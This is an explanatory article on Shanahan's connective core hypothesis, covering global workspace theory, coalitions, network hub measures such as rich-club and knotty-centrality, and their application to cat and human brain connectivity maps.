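# Shanahan's connective core: hub regions, shifting coalitions and the global workspace in brains and artificial networks

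## What are a global workspace, a coalition and a network hub?

The connective core is a small set of brain regions that are richly connected to one another and lie at the centre of the brain's wiring. Murray Shanahan, then professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, proposed in 2010 that these regions are the brain's version of a global workspace. A global workspace is an architecture in which many specialised processes compete for access to a limited-capacity medium, whose current content is available to all of them. The hypothesis combines a psychological theory of consciousness with the mathematics of networks.

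### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. It starts from the question of why conscious capacity is so small in a system as large as the brain, a mismatch Baars describes in *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (1997). People can keep about seven unrelated items in immediate memory, or about four if they cannot rehearse them, and a listener who hears a different story in each ear understands only one. Yet the brain contains a huge number of specialised networks that analyse shapes, regulate temperature and parse sentences all at once, mostly without the person being aware of it.

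Baars's answer is that the narrow, conscious part gives access to the rest. The word "set" means one thing after "tennis" and another after "tools". Readers switch between these meanings without effort, and their search through some 100,000 known words is entirely unconscious. At the time, no experiment had shown people combining two words in this way without being aware of them. Baars concluded that consciousness lets separate specialist processes work on the same material. He compared this to a theatre with a small bright spot on the stage and a large audience in the dark. The audience stands for the unconscious specialists, which do most of the processing.

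In *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, Shanahan (2010) presents the theory as having two tenets. The first is that the brains of humans and some other animals have the workspace architecture. The second is that processing is conscious when it passes through the workspace and unconscious when it stays inside the specialists. Activity alternates between competition and broadcast. During competition, processes or groups of processes compete to determine the workspace's content and shut out their rivals. During broadcast, that content spreads to processes throughout the system. Binocular rivalry illustrates the competition. If an experimenter shows vertical stripes to one eye and horizontal stripes to the other, most people see one set of stripes and then, after a few seconds, the other, rather than a grid.

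The global workspace architecture came from artificial intelligence, where programmers had built "blackboard" systems in which many expert programs cooperated by posting partial results in a shared memory. An earlier, related design is Oliver Selfridge's pandemonium of 1959, made up of many processes called "demons" that each "shout" when they recognise something. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, remarked at the time that the shouting might correspond to conscious thought and the activity inside each demon to unconscious thought.

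Baars suggested that the workspace might lie in a diffuse activating system that runs from the brainstem through the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed a more specific candidate, the global neuronal workspace, which Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) review in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*. In this version, the workspace consists of excitatory neurons with long axons that connect distant areas of cortex in both directions. These neurons are densest in the prefrontal cortex but are spread over many areas, including the parietal and cingulate cortex. When a signal is strong enough, a subset of them suddenly becomes active together, keeps itself active through feedback, and inhibits the rest. Dehaene and Changeux call this ignition. In recordings from people, about 200 to 300 milliseconds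 after a stimulus appears, brain activity starts to differ between trials where the person notices it and trials where they miss it.

### Access and felt experience

All of this concerns whether information is available for speech, memory, planning and action, which the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness. He distinguishes it from phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience. Whether the first is enough for the second is a further question. Dehaene and his colleague Lionel Naccache proposed in 2001 that global availability is what people experience as a conscious state. Critics think that felt experience and global availability could each occur without the other. Mashour and colleagues, who include Dehaene and Changeux, say the importance of Block's distinction is hotly debated, and they mostly write "conscious access" where others would write "consciousness".

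Experiments also bear on this disagreement. Two electrical waves often follow a consciously perceived stimulus, one at around 260 milliseconds and a later one called the P3b. Workspace theorists have treated the P3b as a sign of ignition, but only the earlier wave appears when people report having seen a stimulus that was irrelevant to their task. Either the P3b reflects what people do with an experience after having it, or they did not see the irrelevant stimulus but could have if they had attended to it. Experiments have not settled which explanation is correct.

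Shanahan explains in *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind* that Wittgenstein's later philosophy gives him reason to stop asking what consciousness is and to ask instead how people use the word. For the science, he asks only what differs between closely matched conscious and unconscious conditions. Readers who believe that felt experience poses a further problem will not think this solves it, but they can still assess his claims about brain wiring.

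### What Shanahan wanted, and what a coalition is

Shanahan's background was in artificial intelligence. In 2005 he and Baars argued that a workspace helps with the frame problem, the puzzle of how a mind with limited resources finds what is relevant among everything it knows. Broadcast removes the need for a central search, because each specialist receives the information and may or may not respond. In *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, Shanahan recalls that he found Dehaene's work compelling but largely confined to the human brain. He had been a visitor in Nicky Clayton's comparative cognition laboratory in Cambridge, where he learned how much birds can do with brains organised very differently from those of mammals. He wanted a general theory that researchers could then map onto each species. He based it on network topology, the pattern of connections, and neural dynamics, the way activity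 over those connections changes with time.

Shanahan uses the word "processes" loosely, comparing them to groups of people in a busy department store. An observer can count the queue at a till as a group, or the whole shoe department, or a family split between two departments, and no grouping is uniquely correct. Brain processes likewise exist at many scales, from hundreds of neurons to hundreds of millions, and they overlap.

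A coalition is a temporary group of such processes that influence one another and act together. Shanahan's example is a dog on a country walk that catches the scent of a dead rat. Sniffing draws air over receptors in the dog's nose, the resulting activity steers its head and legs, and the movement changes what it smells next. Each process continuously affects the others for as long as the episode lasts, and none comes first. When a familiar spaniel barks, the dog looks up, the first coalition breaks apart, and another forms with partly different members.

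So far, the dog could manage without a workspace, using a fixed repertoire of coalitions formed by evolution or practice. But a new situation may call for a combination of processes the animal has never used. Those processes may have no direct connection, since the brain has no room to connect every pair. Shanahan proposed that a workspace lets them influence one another even so. The brain's wiring has to make this possible, and graph theory provides the terms for describing that requirement.

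### A network of twelve towns

Twelve imaginary towns lie in three valleys, four to each. Every town has a road to each of the other three in its valley. Northgate, Eastgate and Westgate, one in each valley, also have a road to each other gate town. There are 21 roads in all.

The towns are *nodes* and the roads are *edges*. In studies of whole brains, a node is usually a region and an edge is a connection between two regions. Real connections have a direction and a strength, which this example leaves out to keep the arithmetic short.

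A node's *degree* is the number of edges it has. Gate towns have degree five, and all other towns have degree three. The *shortest path* between two nodes is the route with the fewest edges, and its length is the number of those edges. The shortest path from an ordinary town in the north to an ordinary town in the east goes through Northgate and Eastgate and has length three. The average shortest-path length over all 66 pairs of towns is about 2.1.

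The *clustering coefficient* of a node is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that have an edge between them. An ordinary town scores 1, since its three neighbours all have roads to one another. Northgate has five neighbours, which make ten pairs. Four of those pairs have a road between them, three within its valley and the pair of Eastgate and Westgate, so Northgate scores 0.4. The average over the twelve towns is 0.85.

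A *module* is a set of nodes with dense connections to one another and sparse connections to the rest of the network. Modules matter in the brain because a process can do specialised work only if its parts affect one another more than the rest of the brain affects them.

A *small-world network* is a sparse network with more clustering than a random one and paths about as short. Suppose a road-builder scattered the same 21 roads over the twelve towns at random. Any two neighbours of a town would then have a road between them about as often as any other pair, which is 21 times in 66, so clustering would be about 0.32. The average path would be about two. The valleys have well over twice the clustering for nearly the same path length. (With a third of all possible roads in place they are hardly sparse, but that is the price of an example small enough to check by hand.)

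Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz made the idea precise in 1998. They started with a ring in which each node connects only to those nearby, then moved one end of an occasional edge to a random node. A few such shortcuts shorten paths all over the ring and barely reduce clustering. Modules alone do not keep paths short. If the valleys lay in a long chain, each with a road only to the next, clustering would stay high, but the average path would grow with every valley added.

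### Two kinds of hub

*Betweenness centrality* is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that run through a given node. There are 55 pairs of towns that don't include Northgate. The shortest path runs through Northgate for 24 of them, which are all the pairs with one town in the northern valley and one outside it. Northgate's betweenness is therefore 44 per cent, compared with zero for an ordinary town.

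*The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (Shanahan, 2012) defines a *hub* as a node that has unusually many connections or lies on unusually many short paths. The gate towns meet both criteria. They are *connector hubs*, which link modules, whereas a *provincial hub* links nodes within its own module. Millford, an ordinary town in the western valley, would become a provincial hub if four hamlets were added to the valley, each with a single road to Millford. It would then have seven roads, more than any gate town, all within the valley.

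Researchers often separate the two kinds with the participation coefficient. *Changes in global and regional modularity associated with increasing working memory load* gives the formula, which squares the fraction of a node's edges that go to each module, adds up the squares and subtracts the sum from 1. A node whose edges all stay in one module scores 0, and the score rises as they spread more evenly over several. For Northgate the sum is (3/5)² + (1/5)² + (1/5)² = 0.44, so it scores 0.56.

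| Town, with the hamlets added | Degree | Betweenness | Participation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westgate | 5 | 53% | 0.56 |
| Northgate | 5 | 34% | 0.56 |
| Millford | 7 | 48% | 0 |
| Ordinary northern town | 3 | 0% | 0 |

Millford has the highest degree and a higher betweenness than Northgate, although travellers from other valleys need it only to reach Millford itself or its hamlets. A study that ranks brain regions by either measure can therefore put a local centre above a region that links distant systems. The participation coefficient also has weaknesses. A remote farm with two roads, each to a different valley, would score 0.5 without being a hub in any useful sense. Every score also depends on where the researcher drew the boundaries between modules.

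### Roads and traffic

Structural connectivity is the set of physical connections between brain regions. Anatomists find these connections in animals by injecting tracers into the brain, and in living people by using diffusion magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which infers the course of nerve fibres from the movement of water along them. Functional connectivity is the statistical dependence between regions' activities, such as a correlation between two regions' signals in a functional MRI scan.

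In the town example, the roads are the structural connectivity. A functional measure would be whether grain prices in two towns rise and fall together. Two of Millford's hamlets have no road between them, but their prices will move together if both buy their grain in Millford. A road may also exist that nobody is using this month. Shanahan argues that a fibre tract between two brain regions doesn't guarantee that one influences the other, and that correlated activity is a better sign of current influence but doesn't show what influence a region could have.

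He still gives weight to anatomy because, he argues, a brain region can directly influence only the regions to which it has a direct connection. The map of connections is therefore good evidence of the routes information can take, though not of the routes it takes at a given moment. On the Internet, by contrast, two computers can exchange data over many alternative routes, so the layout of the cables is poor evidence of who is communicating with whom.

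### Why a measurement needs a null model

A clustering coefficient of 0.85 is hard to interpret by itself. If every town had a road to every other, clustering would be 1 and every path would have length 1, but the network would have no organisation. Researchers therefore compare a measured network with a null model, a set of randomised networks that share some of its basic properties. Features of the measured network that the randomised networks lack need explaining.

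The result can depend on which properties the null model keeps. In the original twelve towns, all three gate towns have roads to one another. If the null model keeps only the number of towns and roads, three given towns form such a triangle about one time in thirty, so the gate towns' triangle looks deliberate. But the gate towns also have more roads than other towns, and towns with many roads will often be connected to one another by chance. In a null model that keeps every town's degree and shuffles only where the roads lead, the same triangle appears roughly one time in five, which makes it much less surprising. This is why the usual null model in brain studies preserves degrees, and why the rich-club coefficient, which measures how tightly high-degree nodes connect to one another, has to be compared with such a model.

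Functional networks require even more care, because if the activity of one region correlates strongly with that of two others, those two will tend to correlate with each other even if nothing connects them. These triangles raise the clustering coefficient, and comparing the network with a null model that only shuffles edges will make them look like organisation.

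## What does the connective core hypothesis claim?

Shanahan proposed the connective core to explain cognitive integration, an animal's ability to apply everything it knows to its current situation. Even people sometimes fail at this. In his 2012 paper, Shanahan describes removing the U-bend from under his sink and then pouring the dirty water from it back down the plughole. He knew where the water would go, but this knowledge didn't affect what he did.

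Shanahan's main example of success is Betty, a New Caledonian crow in an experiment that Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik published in 2002. A bucket of food stood in a tube, out of her reach, and she had only a straight piece of wire. She bent the wire into a hook and used it to retrieve the bucket. Four-year-old children consistently fail at this kind of wire-bending, though eight-year-olds typically manage it. Betty had apparently combined her experience of bending pliable materials with her experience of using tools to get food, which she had never done before.

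Shanahan cautions that success requires planning only on the first attempt, and that even then luck or a lot of trial and error could explain it. He uses such experiments to motivate his theory and doesn't claim to explain their results, because he thinks trying to do so at this stage would produce "just-so stories". The hypothesis therefore doesn't depend on how Betty succeeded, but her case raises the question he wants to answer, which is how a brain could bring these two skills together when nothing marked them as relevant to each other.

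### The coalition formation problem

A planning program in artificial intelligence would search for the answer by building a tree of possible action sequences, working forwards from the present or backwards from the goal. It usually keeps unexplored branches in a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first removed. Shanahan doubts that Betty's brain did this. A neural equivalent of a stack is hard to identify, and searching one possibility at a time would waste the brain's capacity to do many things at once. There are also a huge number of non-obvious things a crow could do with a wire.

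He looks instead to systems that settle on an answer. In a Hopfield net, a simple network of artificial neurons, each neuron updates its state based only on the neurons connected to it. Through these updates, the network settles into the stored pattern closest to its input, without any part running a search. Shanahan suggests that a plan could emerge from local interactions in a similar way, but in a network with a more complex layout and much richer activity. Retrieving a stored pattern would also not have been enough for Betty, who needed a combination she had not already stored.

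The coalition formation problem, as he calls it, is how a coalition can form when neither evolution nor learning has wired its members together in advance. The members of a useful coalition must also be relevant, since a courtship dance will not help a bird to reach food. They must work well together too. In the trap-tube test, pulling a plunger one way gets the food and pulling it the other way loses it, although both actions look equally relevant. Finally, one coalition must win, because an animal can't move left and right at the same time.

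The simplest solution would be to connect every process to every other. For *n* processes this takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each process connects to *n* − 1 others and each link joins two processes. If each process has a single link to a shared core, *n* links are enough.

| Processes | Links between all pairs | Links to a shared core |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |
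| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 10,000 |

The hubs in the core also need links to each other. Linking every pair of ten hubs takes 45 links, so 100 processes, each linked to one hub, would need 145 links in total. Any two processes would then be at most three links apart. A chain of 100 processes would need only 99 links, but two processes in it would be about 34 links apart on average.

Coalitions can also be larger than pairs. Twenty processes can form more than a million different groups, so a brain could not keep a dedicated circuit for each one, and with a connective core it doesn't need to.

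### What the core does

In *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, Shanahan hypothesizes that the brain contains a pronounced connective core that can spread the influence of a process or coalition throughout the brain, and that only one coalition can take over the core at a time. He relates this hypothesis to both consciousness and cognition in the book. In the 2012 paper, he concentrates on cognition and claims that a brain's capacity for cognitive integration depends on having a pronounced core. He proposes that the core is a locus of broadcast, a medium of coupling and an arena for competition.

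The first step is broadcast. When a bird sees an unexpected piece of wire, activity in its visual areas influences the core, whose many connections carry that influence through the forebrain. This activates processes linked to things the bird can do with the wire, such as picking it up, pecking at it or using it as a prod. Unrelated processes stay inactive, and no central process has to decide which ones are relevant.

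In the book, Shanahan says that a signal carries information if it can vary and if the activity of the process receiving it varies as a result. Broadcast in this sense means widespread influence, so the core can send different signals to different regions, which may respond differently.

Suppose the active processes now include one for bending pliable things and one for reaching food with a tool, and these have no direct connection. Both can influence the core and it can influence both, so they can influence each other through it. This coupling lets them form a coalition that has never existed before.

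Other coalitions will be forming as well, perhaps one for poking at the bucket with the straight wire. The core has limited capacity, so the coalitions compete for it. Shanahan proposes that the winner takes all. The coalition that comes to drive the core's activity prevents the members of rival coalitions from influencing one another through the core. Callers on a busy telephone line, by contrast, share it fairly by waiting their turn or putting up with poorer sound. If the bending coalition wins, it controls the bird's movements and the bird makes a hook.

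The sight of the hook then disturbs this coalition, though its own internal activity would eventually have broken it up anyway. Visual areas influence the core again, a new broadcast activates a different set of processes, and a coalition for lowering the hook into the tube can form.

### Serial from parallel

Only one coalition holds the core at a time, so the brain passes through a series of global states. Each state results from a huge number of processes competing and cooperating in parallel. Shanahan summarizes this as "unity from multiplicity, serial from parallel". The states are metastable, meaning the brain stays near each one for a while and then leaves it.

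A later step can build on an earlier one only if some information carries over. Shanahan suggests that some members of a coalition stay active after it breaks up, retain information, and join a later one. Studies of animals with brain damage on tasks that require waiting before responding link this kind of memory to the prefrontal cortex in mammals and to a region called the nidopallium caudolaterale in birds.

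The book also explains how a brain could search without a stack. Shanahan argues that if small disturbances affect which state comes next, the brain can return to an earlier state and follow it with a different one than before. The bird could think of prodding the bucket, return to the sight of the wire, and this time think of bending it. A brain that searched this way might not try every possibility.

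### The frame problem

The hypothesis grew out of earlier work on how a mind finds what is relevant. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is the difficulty of telling a program that reasons in formal logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Painting a chair changes its colour but not its position. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later used the same name for a broader puzzle about kinds of thinking, such as reasoning by analogy, that can draw on anything a person knows. He argued that searching so much knowledge would be computationally infeasible, and that cognitive science had no idea how such thinking works.

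Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, replied that a large amount of stored knowledge isn't an obstacle in itself. A computer can search a suitably ordered tree of *n* items in about log₂ *n* steps, so a billion items take about 30 steps. The brain presumably has no such trees, but Shanahan and Baars argued that it can divide the work among many processes. For example, a process that is always ready to detect elephant shapes responds when one appears in an inkblot, and competes for the workspace. The person doesn't have to check first for a face, then for a butterfly, and so on.

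They tested this argument against existing computer models of analogy, which search many stored cases for one whose structure matches the present case. On an ordinary serial computer, the worst-case running time of a model called ARCS grows with the square of the number of stored cases. Another model, MAC/FAC, compares the present case with each stored case separately. With enough parallel hardware, it can make all the comparisons at once, so its running time depends on the complexity of the cases, not their number.

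Shanahan and Baars concede that MAC/FAC would suit other parallel designs just as well as a workspace. They think a third model, LISA, fits the workspace more closely. In LISA, propositions enter a small working memory one at a time, and stored propositions respond to each in parallel. This makes their answer plausible, but the speed depends on the brain having enough processes to examine all the stored cases at once.

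Betty's problem is harder than the inkblot because the relevance of bending the wire depends on a combination of facts. The inkblot alone is enough to activate an elephant detector, but the fact that wire bends matters only because the bucket is out of reach and a straight wire will not lift it. In the 2012 paper, Shanahan acknowledges that activating the relevant processes solves only half the problem, because they can still combine in a vast number of ways. He says that the competition between coalitions should favour those with better expected outcomes and that experience will shape this competition, but he leaves the details aside. The hypothesis therefore gives a better explanation of how a new coalition could form than of why a good one would win.

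### The models of 2006 and 2008

*A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006) describes a simulated robot that rehearsed actions before performing them, to make good outcomes more likely. Its controller had almost 40,000 artificial neurons, each of which compared its input with a table of stored inputs and gave the output listed for the closest match. One group of neurons, the workspace, broadcast its pattern to three other areas, which competed to supply the next pattern.

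In one run, the robot stood among three coloured cylinders and could see only the green one straight ahead. It had a trained tendency to turn right when it saw green, and a weaker one to turn left. A purely reactive robot would have turned right immediately, but the controller held each action back until its priority was high enough. Meanwhile, the green image spread from the workspace, and one area responded with an image of a red cylinder, which should follow a right turn. The red image activated "punish" neurons, which lowered the priority of turning right until turning left overtook it. The controller then rehearsed a left turn, which led to an image of a blue cylinder and activated "reward" neurons. The robot turned left about 17 seconds after the green cylinder came into view.

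In a separate run without camera input, Shanahan measured how closely the pattern in each of the three areas matched the workspace's. The system alternated between stable periods, in which the workspace's pattern had spread to one or more areas, and short bursts of change, in which the areas competed to replace it. Parallel activity had thus produced serial steps, as the hypothesis requires.

However, the robot did not combine skills as Betty apparently did. A training script had already supplied every association it used, including what it would see after each turn and which colours were bad. Shanahan notes that he used the workspace only for deliberation, not to put together a response to a new situation. He also built the workspace into the model as a component, so the model doesn't show that a set of network hubs would do the same job.

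Shanahan's 2008 model used spiking neurons, which exchange brief pulses as real neurons do. Dehaene and his colleagues had already used such neurons to model competition for access to a workspace, and Shanahan concentrated on broadcast. The simulated workspace produced a sequence of patterns, each of which sustained itself for a time before the next replaced it. Shanahan later described the model's workspace nodes as functional analogues of the connective core.

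Shanahan acknowledged that these models leave out coalition formation, the central part of the hypothesis. In a model he published in 2010, coalitions of oscillators do form and break up, but the model has no connective core. When he wrote in 2012, no model had combined all the parts. He wanted a simulated brain, with a core of hubs and separate regions for the senses, movement, memory and emotion, to control a robot that had basic motives and could learn. He thought only a model of this kind could show cognitive integration.

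### What the hypothesis adds to Baars and Dehaene

Baars described the function of a workspace, and Dehaene and Changeux proposed that neurons with long axons perform this function in the human brain. In 2006 Shanahan compared the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network. He left open whether its signals travel through the thalamus, directly between areas of cortex, or both, and he didn't expect it to be in any one place. Shanahan and Connor argued in *Modeling the Neural Basis of Cognitive Integration and Consciousness* that a workspace is likely to emerge in the small-world networks that evolution seems to favour.

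The connective core hypothesis makes the idea of a global workspace more specific, because it identifies the workspace by its position in the network. Researchers can look for a central set of hubs in any mapped brain, including brains without a mammal-like layered cortex. Shanahan also gives coupling more importance. In his account, the workspace both makes information widely available and provides the route through which processes with no direct connection can begin to work together.

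### What the wiring cannot show

A map of connections can show only that a core could broadcast, and Shanahan calls the core a "potential" locus of broadcast. Showing that broadcast occurs requires recordings of activity spreading from the core to the rest of the brain, preferably along with evidence that interfering with the core stops it. Shanahan also allows that this kind of organisation may first have evolved more to save the space and energy that long connections take up than to support intelligence.

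The winner-takes-all claim goes further beyond what the wiring implies. Limited capacity makes coalitions compete, but they could still share it, as the telephone network shows. A core with several hubs might even carry two coalitions at once. Suppose the twelve towns gain a fourth valley, whose gate town, Southgate, has a road to each of the other three gates. Travellers between the northern and eastern valleys would then never meet travellers between the southern and western ones. Something other than the roads would have to keep one group out while the other was travelling.

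Shanahan's argument that an animal has only one body shows that incompatible movements must exclude each other, but not that a single coalition must control the whole core. In the book, he imagines a commuter who walks across Victoria Station on autopilot while thinking about a quarrel with his wife. One coalition guides his feet while another holds the core. Exclusion therefore needs its own mechanism. In the 2006 robot, a separate component modelled on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, chose between competing actions. In 2012 Shanahan presumed that similar mechanisms settle the competition for the core, but he did not show how.

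Binocular rivalry, in which people see one of two conflicting images at a time, is evidence that some contents exclude others, but it doesn't show that the exclusion takes place in a core of hubs.

### What would count against it

The hypothesis still makes claims that evidence could contradict.

- If a connective core is necessary for sophisticated cognition, no animal should have the second without the first. Shanahan recalls that he predicted a core in birds before anyone had assembled a map of a whole bird brain. An animal with a core and little intelligence would not count against him, because he says that a core is no guarantee of cognitive sophistication.
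- Conscious and unconscious events should affect the core differently. While the commuter walks on autopilot, the processing that guides him should have little influence on it. When he notices that the station entrance is closed, the coalition that responds should dominate it. Events that people notice and can report but that leave the core unaffected would be evidence against the hypothesis, and so would unnoticed events that take it over.
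- Two rival coalitions that drove the core together for long periods would contradict the winner-takes-all claim, although broadcast and coupling could survive without it.
- Disrupting the core should make it harder to combine skills in new ways, while leaving familiar routines closer to normal. Damage to a single hub would be a weak test. Shanahan expects damage to part of the core to impair its working, but not always to cause coma or loss of consciousness, because there are usually several routes between any two nodes. A stronger test would disrupt most of the core at once and find that animals could still solve unfamiliar problems as well as before.

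## How can a connective core be found in a network?

Testing most of these claims requires knowing which regions make up the core. A ranking by degree or betweenness identifies hubs but doesn't show whether they connect to one another, so network scientists have developed measures that apply to whole sets of nodes.

### The rich-club coefficient

The rich-club coefficient is named after the way wealthy people might form a club, with edges in place of wealth. The researcher chooses a threshold *k*, removes every node with *k* edges or fewer, and works out what fraction of the possible edges between the remaining nodes exist. If *N* nodes remain, with *E* edges between them, the coefficient is

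φ(*k*) = 2*E* / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

In the network of twelve towns, every town has more than two roads, so φ(2) is 21 out of 66, or 0.32. Only the three gate towns have more than three roads. All three possible roads between them exist, so φ(3) is 1.

A rising coefficient is not enough to identify a rich club, because the coefficient also rises in random networks in which each node keeps its degree. *The rich-club phenomenon across complex network hierarchies* recounts that researchers at first took the rise as the sign of a rich club. In these random networks, the expected number of edges between two nodes is roughly the product of their degrees divided by twice the total number of edges. For two gate towns, this is 5 × 5 / 42, or about 0.6. Dividing the measured coefficient by the one expected at random gives the normalised coefficient, which is about 1.7 for the gate towns.

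For real networks, researchers usually find the expected value by shuffling the edges many times. Van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011), in *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome*, generated 1,000 randomised networks for each brain network. They looked for a range of thresholds over which the normalised coefficient was above 1, then counted how many random networks had a higher coefficient than the brain network over that range.

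The normalised coefficient does not show how dense the club is, as *Ensembles related to the rich-club coefficient for non-evolving networks* (2008) points out. A club with 2 per cent of its possible edges scores 2 if random networks have 1 per cent, while a club with 90 per cent scores only 1.5 if random networks have 60 per cent. *Richclubness test* (2017) therefore recommends subtracting the random value instead of dividing by it, and basing a single significance test on the largest difference. *Generalized Rich-Club Ordering in Networks* (2018) warns that shuffling a network to create the random ones can leave the coefficient too close to its original value, which would make a real club hard to detect.

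### Peeling away the outer nodes

Another method, *k*-core decomposition, removes the least connected nodes first. To find the *k*-core, a researcher deletes every node with fewer than *k* edges, recounts the remaining nodes' edges, and repeats this until every node left has at least *k*. Raising *k* one step at a time produces a series of cores, each inside the last, until no nodes remain.

This corrects one fault of ranking by degree. When Millford had four hamlets, it had more roads than any gate town. The hamlets have only one road each, so they are removed at *k* = 2, which leaves Millford with three roads, like its neighbours.

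However, the method doesn't pick out the gate towns either. All twelve towns survive at *k* = 3. At *k* = 4 the nine ordinary towns are removed, which leaves each gate town with only two roads, so the gate towns are removed too. A finer version records the order in which nodes disappear within each step, and it identifies the gate towns as the innermost group. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) applies this version to a bird's brain. It warns against confusing a *k*-core with a connective core, although a *k*-core can help to identify one.

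### Why degree is not enough

In *Knotty-Centrality*, Shanahan and Wildie (2012) argued that neither method is always enough to find a connective core. They described a network in which every path between two outer modules passes through a middle module, yet none of the middle module's nodes has an unusually high degree.

A small network of this kind illustrates the problem. It has four core nodes, all linked to each other, and four modules, each made up of four nodes that are also all linked to each other. Each core node is also linked to the gateway node of a different module. The network has 20 nodes and 34 links in total.

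The core nodes and the gateways all have degree four, and the other twelve nodes have degree three. The eight core and gateway nodes have 10 of the 28 possible links between them, so φ(3) is 0.357. Random networks with the same degrees would have about seven links among these eight nodes, so the coefficient is higher than expected. But it can't separate the core from the gateways, because any threshold on degree keeps or removes them together.

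The *k*-core decomposition removes all 20 nodes at *k* = 4, and it happens to remove the core nodes last, which is the right order. But if each module gains a fifth node linked to its other four, the gateways have degree five, while the core nodes and the ordinary nodes have degree four. The decomposition then removes the core nodes in the first round at *k* = 5 and the gateways last. The rich-club coefficient also fails to identify the core, because the gateways now have the highest degree and no two of them are linked.

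### Knotty-centrality

Shanahan and Wildie's alternative scores a set of nodes on both parts of the definition of a connective core, rich interconnection and centrality. The knotty-centrality of a set *S* is

KC(*S*) = (density of links within *S*) × (*S*'s share of all betweenness).

The density is the number of links within *S* divided by the number possible. The share is the total betweenness of the nodes in *S* divided by the total for all nodes in the network. Both lie between 0 and 1, so knotty-centrality does too. It is 0 if no two nodes in *S* are linked, and 1 if every two are linked and no shortest path runs through a node outside *S*, as with the three gate towns. The measure is undefined for a network in which every node is linked to every other, because the total betweenness is then 0.

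Betweenness in the 20-node network is simplest to give as a number of pairs instead of a percentage. Each core node lies between the four other nodes of its module and the remaining 15 nodes, or 4 × 15 = 60 pairs. Each gateway lies between the three ordinary nodes of its module and the other 16 nodes, or 3 × 16 = 48 pairs. Ordinary nodes lie between no pairs. The total is 4 × 60 + 4 × 48 = 432, and the four core nodes account for 240 of it.

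| Set | Links present | Density | Share of betweenness | Knotty-centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three core nodes | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Four core nodes | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Four core nodes and one gateway | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.467 |
| Four core nodes and four gateways | 10 of 28 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.357 |
| One whole module | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The *knotty centre* is the set with the highest score, here the four core nodes. Removing a core node lowers the set's share of betweenness without raising its density. Adding a gateway raises the share of betweenness by a fifth but lowers the density by three tenths. The core nodes also score highest in the version with five nodes per module, where both of the other methods fail.

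Shanahan and Wildie also define a compact version, which includes the proportion of the network's nodes outside the set and so favours small sets. They were unsure which version is more informative, or whether researchers need both.

The knotty-centre index compares the best score in the measured network with the best score expected in random networks with the same degrees. An index above 1 indicates a knotty centre. Shanahan and Wildie caution that such comparisons can mislead when a property scales differently with network size in the randomised networks.

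### Searching for the best set

A network of *N* nodes has 2*ᴺ* possible sets of nodes. For the 52 regions in Shanahan and Wildie's map of the cat's cortex, that is about 4.5 quadrillion sets, too many to score one by one.

The basic algorithm takes the ten nodes with the highest betweenness and scores all 1,024 of their subsets. It then adds nodes to the best subset as long as the score rises. An improved version repeats the exhaustive stage with the next nodes in the ranking. It also ranks nodes partly by the betweenness of their neighbours, so that it tries nodes with important connections early.

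The algorithm can stop at a set that no single change would improve, even though a quite different set scores higher. Shanahan and Wildie checked for this by repeating the search on their brain networks with the nodes in random orders, and found nothing better. This makes it less likely that the algorithm missed a much better set, but doesn't prove that it found the best one. The method handled networks of around 5,000 nodes and 10,000 edges, but Shanahan and Wildie thought larger networks would need more efficient techniques.

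Shanahan and Wildie also tested the measure on artificial networks of 256 nodes. On average, three standard kinds of random network, two with modules and one with a few very high-degree nodes, showed no more of a rich club or a knotty centre than their shuffled equivalents. Networks built to have a rich club also had a knotty centre, but those built to have a knotty centre did not have a rich club. When they added direct links between neighbouring outer modules, the central module became less important because some paths could now bypass it, and the index changed accordingly.

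In real networks, the rich club and the knotty centre can have few or no members in common. In the power grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 nodes, the rich club has 26 members and the knotty centre has four, with no overlap. In a network of 1,589 scientists who study networks, linked by joint papers, the rich club has 27 members and the knotty centre has eight. They share only one person, Mark Newman, who compiled the data.

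The power grid also shows why the index and the score need to be reported together. Its knotty centre has four of six possible edges and 4.7 per cent of all betweenness, so its knotty-centrality is only about 0.03. That is high compared with random networks of the same size and degrees. But a set with so little of the grid's betweenness would be a poor candidate for a medium through which the whole network communicates.

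### The cat and the human

The measures agree much better on the cat's cortex. Shanahan and Wildie used a map that other researchers had assembled from many tracer studies. The knotty centre contains 13 of the 52 regions, including all 11 whose degree is more than one standard deviation above the average. Zamora-López and colleagues had already identified those 11 as a rich club. The other two regions in the knotty centre are a visual area and a prefrontal area. The compact knotty centre has nine regions, all from the same 11.

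Those eleven regions come from all four major systems in the cat's cortex. *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* lists three visual areas, one auditory area, two touch and movement areas, and five frontal and limbic areas. If a connective core links specialised modules, it should include regions from every system, as this set does.

The human results are less tidy because the knotty centre is large. Shanahan and Wildie used a map of 66 cortical regions that Hagmann and colleagues had made from diffusion scans of five people. The knotty centre contains every region in the "structural core" that Hagmann's team had identified, but it covers at least 27 of the 66 regions, more than 40 per cent of the network. The formula allows this because a set keeps growing as long as each new region increases the set's share of betweenness by a larger factor than it reduces the density. If many regions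 each have a modest share, growth can continue for a long time.

The compact version gives eleven regions. Six of them, including the precuneus and the superior parietal cortex on both sides of the brain, are among the 14 regions in Hagmann's structural core.

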